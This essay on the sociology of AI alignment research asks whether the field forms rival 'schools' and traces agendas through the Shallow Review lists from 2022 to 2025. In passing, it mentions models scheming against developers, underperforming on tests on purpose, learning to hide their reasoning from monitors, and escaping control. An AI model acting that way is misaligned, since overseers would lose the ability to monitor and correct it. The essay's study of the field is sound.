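MIRI is the best candidate for a rival school. Its claim that aligning prosaic AI is probably infeasible contradicts the main premise of Christiano's approach, so nobody can consistently accept both. This applies only to the strict version of MIRI's position. Ngo, for example, hopes to use agent foundations to align ordinary neural networks, so his method is close to MIRI's, but he doesn't necessarily share its pessimism.

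MIRI has also kept its diagnosis while changing its plans several times. Yudkowsky published a technical agenda for "Friendly AI" in 2001. By 2016 the institute had moved towards a more limited AI that would carry out a pivotal act, and Yudkowsky now argues for stopping development. Ngo thinks events have fit Christiano's prediction of gradual progress better than Yudkowsky's prediction of a sudden leap, but the MIRI camp still expects disaster by default. Lakatos would say it gave up part of the protective belt and kept the hard core. Whether that was reasonable depends on whether the revised theory predicts anything new.

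The agent foundations camp's weakness is recruitment. Christiano once worked on similar problems but went on to lead a rival approach, and the camp now produces few papers. Resolution may train more theorists, but they could take up the camp's interest in theory without sharing MIRI's view that catastrophe is very likely.

Supporters of pragmatic alignment think researchers can make useful progress on alignment by working with systems much like today's, which MIRI denies. The camp has prominent defenders who answer their critics, and it attracts many newcomers. But it is little more than ten years old, and its methods have already moved from human feedback towards AIs that supervise other AIs. Its supporters can describe this as one continuous effort to improve oversight, while Ngo thinks the original safety argument was lost along the way. It is hard to tell whether members of the camp share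 a position or only a set of tools until they say which claims they would keep if their present methods failed.

Constellation and the prosaic cluster would not count as separate schools. Control researchers at Redwood and at AI companies can accept the same premises, and no one has identified a belief that Karnofsky had to change to move to Anthropic. The mainstream cluster would not count as a school either, because no claim unites its members against the others. The structural risk cluster is a less clear case. It has a distinctive diagnosis, but a person can fear both power-seeking AIs and harmful interactions between AIs, and no other map shows the cluster as a party to a dispute.

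The pause or stop movement fails the test for a separate technical school because its members can also belong to MIRI's camp. It fits Frickel and Gross's idea of a movement somewhat better, although its main opponents are companies and governments rather than other scholars.

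## Whether the field is consolidating: agendas followed from year to year

Surveys and maps of the camps mostly show the field at one moment. To see whether it is consolidating, we have to follow the same agendas through several years of lists.

Four lists cover the period from 2022 to 2025. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, by Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland (2022), described 24 approaches. The other three are editions of the Shallow Review: *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023), *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) and the 2025 edition by Arb Research. No 2026 edition appears to have come out by 5 December 2026, but the 2025 edition came out only in mid-December. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* is more recent, but its headings are too broad for tracking individual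 agendas.

### Why the totals mislead

| Edition | Links | Time spent per entry | Entries for lines of work | Entries for organisations with mixed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 200 | Not given | 49 | 6 |
| 2024 | About 300 | About one hour | 46 | 18 |
| 2025 | About 800 | About two hours | 74 | 0 |

The tallies in the last two columns are approximate for 2023 and 2024 because some entries cover several teams. In 2025, the largest companies have a separate list.

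The number of links quadrupled in two years, but this is probably weak evidence against consolidation, because most of the increase seems to come from a more thorough search. The compilers write in *Methodology* that "We looked harder and the field has grown", and they put the field's growth at about 20% a year. At that rate, the 300 links of 2024 would have become 360 in 2025, so growth explains only about 60 of the 500 extra links.

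The rules for getting onto the list also changed. In 2023, Gavin Leech included an agenda if he had heard of it and at least one person had recently worked on it. The 2024 edition added searches of conferences and preprints, and by 2025 the compilers were sorting thousands of links that a program had collected.

The number of entries for lines of work rose much less than the number of links, and the whole increase came in 2025, when the compilers redrew their taxonomy. Entries on evaluations rose from three to twelve. Researchers had already been testing whether models scheme against their developers or deliberately do badly in tests, but the compilers put papers on both subjects in one general entry in 2024 and gave each subject its own entry in 2025.

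The main headings changed as well. The 2023 and 2024 editions separated attempts to understand models from attempts to control them, while Arb Research separates black-box methods from white-box ones, so activation engineering moved from control to the white-box heading. Guaranteed safe AI, which aims to let an AI act only when it can prove that the action is safe, has been under a different heading each year: theory, then control, then safety by construction. A heading can therefore grow or shrink without anyone starting or stopping work.

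Staff estimates are no better for measuring change. The estimate for iterative alignment, the everyday adjustment of models' behaviour, was about 1,000 people in 2023, more than 1,000 in 2024 and more than 500 in 2025. It is very unlikely that half of them left while their employers were expanding.

### Ten agendas by name

Following individual agendas avoids some of these problems. In the next table, matches between entries with different names are judgements based on the entries' stated aims and the people involved.

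| Agenda | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like AGI safety | Own entry | "Social-instinct AGI" | "Social-instinct AGI" | "Brainlike-AGI Safety" | Continued |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | No entry | Own entry | Own entry | Own entry | Continued |
| Control | "Redwood", working on other things | "Redwood: control evaluations" | "Control evaluations" | "Control" | Continued and spread |
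| Iterative alignment | Part of the entries for OpenAI and Anthropic | "Prosaic alignment" | "Iterative alignment" | Two entries | Renamed, then split |
| Oversight of written reasoning | "Externalized Reasoning Oversight" | Own entry, under Anthropic | No public output | "Chain of thought monitoring" | Revived under a new name |
| Guaranteed safe AI | No entry | "Open Agency Architecture" and "Provably safe systems" | One entry | One entry, with Scientist AI separate | Merged |
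| Shard theory | "Team Shard" | Own entry | "(Descendents of) shard theory" | A cross-reference | Absorbed by other agendas |
| MIRI's agent foundations | "MIRI" | No entry | Graveyard | "Agent foundations" | Inactive at MIRI, continued elsewhere |
| OpenAI's Superalignment | "OpenAI" | Own entry | Name in the Graveyard | No named successor | Split up |
| Conjecture's cognitive emulation | "Conjecture", working on other things | Own entry | "Cognitive Software" | No public output | Dormant |

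Some work on nine of these agendas continued in 2025. The exception is Conjecture's plan to build AI that reasons in roughly human ways. The company is still active, but the compilers knew of no public safety research from it that year.

The Graveyard is a misleading measure of how much research has died, because in 2024 it mostly listed organisations and team names. One was David Krueger's laboratory in Cambridge, although the same edition lists his laboratory at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, as active. Another was the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where a small group had used causal models to study what gives an AI an incentive to misbehave. Google DeepMind's safety teams now include a Causal Incentives Working Group.

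In the 2024 edition, the compilers treated only the name "Superalignment" as defunct, not the agenda, which caused an argument in the comments. OpenAI had set up the Superalignment team to prepare for AI systems that could do alignment research themselves, and had promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. A reader objected that the team had dissolved and its leaders had left, but agreed that other people were still pursuing the agenda.

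Shard theory shows how an agenda can lose its identity. Its supporters described an agent's values as many separate influences, or shards, that training strengthens or weakens. By 2024 the compilers considered it "more of an empirical ML agenda". The works they listed under it included one on gradient routing, a training method that confines what a model learns about a subject to chosen parts of the network. Readers could value this method without knowing anything about shards, and in 2025 Arb Research listed a paper on it under unlearning.

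Research on overseeing models' written reasoning seemed to stop, then resumed on a much larger scale. It began in 2022 as roughly one person's summer project to have a language model reason in English so that people could check the reasoning for signs of deception. Two years later the compilers found no public output under that name, but by 2025 companies were selling models that wrote out long chains of reasoning, and an estimated 10 to 100 people were working on how to monitor them. Researchers had also changed their advice. The 2023 edition describes a plan to penalise dangerous-looking reasoning during training, but many researchers now worry that such pressure teaches models to hide their reasoning, which would make monitoring useless.

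Some agendas disappear from a year's list only because the compilers overlooked them. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain circuits behind human social instincts to learn how to build a similar AI safely, was missing from the 2024 list when it first came out. He pointed this out in a comment, and the compilers added him. Without the comment, his agenda would have seemed to stop in 2024 and restart in 2025.

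### Fewer agendas with a leader's name

Nineteen of the 24 approaches in Larsen and Lifland's list are listed under the name of an organisation or a person, compared with none of the 74 agendas in the 2025 list. The 2025 compilers write in *Methodology* that their agendas are now "less charisma-based and more about solution type".

This is partly a choice about titles, but work on some agendas has spread beyond their founders. In 2024 everyone listed under the control agenda came from Redwood Research, and the compilers estimated a staff of nine. A year later they also listed the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The learning-theoretic agenda, by contrast, has always had an impersonal title, but it has never had more than about three full-time researchers and depends heavily on one of them, Vanessa Kosoy.

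The change makes the list less useful for finding schools. Collins traces schools through teachers and pupils, but a list that groups people by method scatters a leader's former students among people who learned the same techniques elsewhere. A school forming around one teacher would have been easier to see in the 2022 list.

### From neurons to sparse coding and back

Interpretability researchers have changed their favourite methods several times in four years. In 2022 Larsen and Lifland described Chris Olah's team at Anthropic as examining neurons, the small units inside a network, and the circuits that connect them. A neuron is hard to interpret if it responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers increasingly turned to sparse coding, usually by training a second, smaller network called a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts.

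The 2024 edition gives sparse autoencoders their own entry, with an estimated 10 to 50 staff. The estimate for sparse coding rose to 50 to 100 in the 2025 edition. Earlier that year, however, one of the leading teams, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reported negative results from applying sparse autoencoders to practical tasks and announced that they would give this research a lower priority.

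Late that year Neel Nanda and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Shallow Review's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes the approach as working directly on concrete safety problems, such as finding a model's hidden goals, without trying to reverse-engineer the whole model. Researchers use lightweight tools, including probes (simple classifiers that look for a concept in a model's internal numbers), and choose test tasks that show whether a tool is useful.

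In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, returned to individual neurons in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata argued that most are understandable after all, and estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. This estimate treats a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate signals, each with its own meaning. Earlier researchers might have concluded that a neuron mixes concepts if it responds to one when positive and another when negative. In November, Anthropic researchers reported a related result in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

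These results challenge the main reason for sparse coding. If most neurons are already clean, there is less need to train a second network to separate the concepts. The disagreement is partly about a fact that researchers can check by examining more models, so it looks more like Collins's rapid-discovery science than a dispute between schools.

The same people also appear on different sides of these changes. Nanda and two of his co-authors, Arthur Conmy and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, were listed under sparse autoencoders in 2024. The 2023 edition lists Cammarata with Olah under "Ambitious mech interp", the attempt to work out every algorithm a model has learned. In 2025 Lee Sharkey appears under both reverse engineering and pragmatic interpretability. They seem to be choosing between tools for much the same purpose, since Arb Research says sparse coding also aims to detect deception and other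 misbehaviour.

The evidence so far suggests that the method has changed but not the school, if there is one. Researchers move freely between reverse engineering and the pragmatic approach, and they can use probes without renouncing reverse engineering. The best argument for a change of school is that the pragmatists have given up the ambition of fully understanding how a model works. Someone who thinks we can't trust a powerful AI without that understanding should regard probes as inadequate, however well they do in tests. That belief could survive any number of changes in technique, and it might eventually separate two groups with their own students.

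Changes like this can distort the count of agendas. Pragmatic interpretability got a new entry in 2025, and sparse coding kept its old one, so the total went up. If the compilers eventually retire sparse coding, the total will fall, and the drop will look like consolidation even if everyone who worked on it is still doing interpretability.

### The case for attrition

If Collins's law applies directly to agendas, most of them should fail to find followers and disappear. The best evidence comes from the smallest ones. The 2023 edition listed thirteen agendas with an estimated staff of three or fewer, and seven of them still had an entry two years later, including the learning-theoretic agenda, Byrnes's work on the brain, and provably safe systems, which had merged into guaranteed safe AI.

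The other six no longer had an entry. They included a plan to give an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics and a study of "performative prediction", where a forecast changes the thing it forecasts. At least one of the six, Redwood's idea of detecting unusual activity inside a model, continues as part of an agenda called heuristic explanations.

So nearly half of the smallest agendas lost their place in two years. Some probably ended when their funding ran out. The study of performative prediction had one researcher and a grant of $33,200, and a project to define disempowerment mathematically had two researchers and $60,300. This fits Collins's expectation that positions without material support will have trouble surviving, but the end of a short grant is a much smaller event than the end of a school.

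The total didn't fall, because new agendas replaced the old ones. One new agenda in 2025 was "hyperstition studies", which examines whether training models on stories about dangerous AI makes them more dangerous. The compilers estimated that one to ten people worked on it.

Leech thinks turnover has been even faster than these figures suggest. He wrote that over the five years to 2023 "the live agendas have changed completely". That is hard to reconcile with Larsen and Lifland's list, which includes MIRI, founded around 2005, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, founded in 2016. Even if he is right, such rapid change would look more like fashion than the process Collins describes, in which positions die out over generations.

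The 2024 edition names eight critics of shard theory, which lost its separate entry the following year, while the learning-theoretic agenda had one named critic and kept its entry. Collins would expect criticism to help a position by drawing attention to it. Two examples can't refute him, but they suggest that an agenda can get plenty of attention and still lose its separate identity if its supporters find more useful things to do.

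### The case for alliance

Guaranteed safe AI is the clearest example of agendas merging. In 2023 there were two similar proposals. Davidad's Open Agency Architecture would have AI build a detailed simulation of the world and check plans against it. Steve Omohundro and Max Tegmark wanted AI systems to supply a proof of safety with each recommended action. Leech hoped the two would merge, and a year later they shared an entry with work by Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others.

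The alliance was loose from the start. The 2024 edition calls it "a multi-team agenda with some big differences", and in 2025 Bengio's Scientist AI had its own entry. The timing doesn't fit Collins's view that weak positions unite, since these researchers came together when the British government was offering them generous funding. They may have united simply because their plans needed many of the same mathematical tools.

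Theorists may also be forming an alliance. Arb Research ends its review with a reflection by Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations. Over a decade, Demski had watched research partners drift apart as they discovered deep differences in taste. Then conversations with colleagues became more useful to their research, and they seemed to have "arrived at a shared space". Collins would expect theorists to unite, because theory has been losing ground to experiments. Resolution has also recruited theorists from several agendas, which is further evidence of an alliance.

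But Demski describes only one circle of colleagues, and Resolution is a single organisation. If alliances were common, researchers from different agendas would defend each other against the same opponents, but lists of agendas don't record whether they do.

### The case for a division of labour

Anthropic's organisation chart strongly supports the idea that agendas divide up a shared job. Arb Research names thirteen safety teams there, including separate ones for interpretability, control, scalable oversight and the character of the company's models. A company has little reason to pay for so many teams if the success of one would make the others worthless. In 2023, Leech had already described the field's actual plan as combining a dozen imperfect methods and hoping that together they would be enough.

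The shortage of published criticism is also consistent with researchers working on different parts of the same problem, since they have little need to refute each other. The compilers looked for critiques of each agenda and report finding none for 21 of the 64 entries in the 2024 edition. Hardly anyone may have noticed some of these agendas, though, which would be a bad sign for their survival.

Control is a problem for this account because readers disagreed about its value. One reader of the 2024 edition saw the growing interest in control as "giving up" on AI that shares human values, and argued that nobody could control something much smarter than people forever. Another replied that control widens the safety margin, because it might catch a model that is barely capable of escaping and would let researchers get useful work out of it in the meantime. A reader of the 2025 edition thought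 control might make a catastrophe more likely by preventing the small incidents that could warn people of the danger.

The second reader sees control as one part of a shared job. The other two see it as a mistake, and the way companies organise their teams won't change their minds. Companies can employ people who disagree about this, as long as each team produces something the company wants. So the division of labour reflects researchers' daily work better than their beliefs about the future.

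Together, the lists suggest that there is a division of labour among most of the larger agendas and that many of the smallest are disappearing. They contain little evidence of widespread alliances and none that the number of agendas is falling towards six, though three years of data cannot show what will remain after a generation.

### What could limit the number of agendas

Funders can limit how far the field consolidates, because including a research area in a call for proposals can keep an agenda going or persuade people to start one. In 2025, for example, Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas.

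Attention may be scarcer than money. Leech admitted of the 2023 list that "No one has read all of this material, including us", and the list has grown a great deal since. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They found that when a field publishes many papers a year, a larger share of citations goes to already well-known papers, and the list of the most-cited papers changes less from year to year. A new paper is also less likely to become highly cited or to displace earlier work.

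Chu and Evans explain this by saying that overloaded readers fall back on papers everyone knows, and that when so many new ideas compete at once, none gets enough sustained attention to build a following. This resembles Collins's account of latecomers, but the connection is an inference, because Chu and Evans measured citations to papers, and a famous paper can serve several schools or none. Their results also don't suggest a particular limit on the number of schools, such as six. The effect may be much weaker in AI safety, which publishes far fewer papers than the largest fields in their data, where the total is tens of thousands a year.

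If the inference is right, growth in people and money would allow more research agendas while concentrating readers' attention on a few positions they already knew. The list of agendas could then grow for years without making it any easier for a new school to form.

AI may soon remove another limit, the supply of researchers. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. OpenAI's Superalignment team was preparing for something close to this in 2023.

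AI is much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. The 60% score is only weak evidence of any ability, because guessing would give 50% with a standard error of about five percentage points. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

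An agenda that once needed a team could therefore continue with one person and a group of agents, and fewer agendas would end for lack of staff. But people would still have to decide which results deserved attention, and they would have many more to choose from. If Collins is right that attention limits the number of schools, research that needs fewer people would add agendas but leave the number of schools about the same. This too is an inference, since neither study looked at schools.

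Automated research could also affect agendas very unevenly. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers already knew how to measure. Agent foundations has no comparable score for an AI agent to improve, so funders who want quick results might move their money to agendas that have one. Automated research could then increase the number of agendas while making it harder for theorists to find successors.
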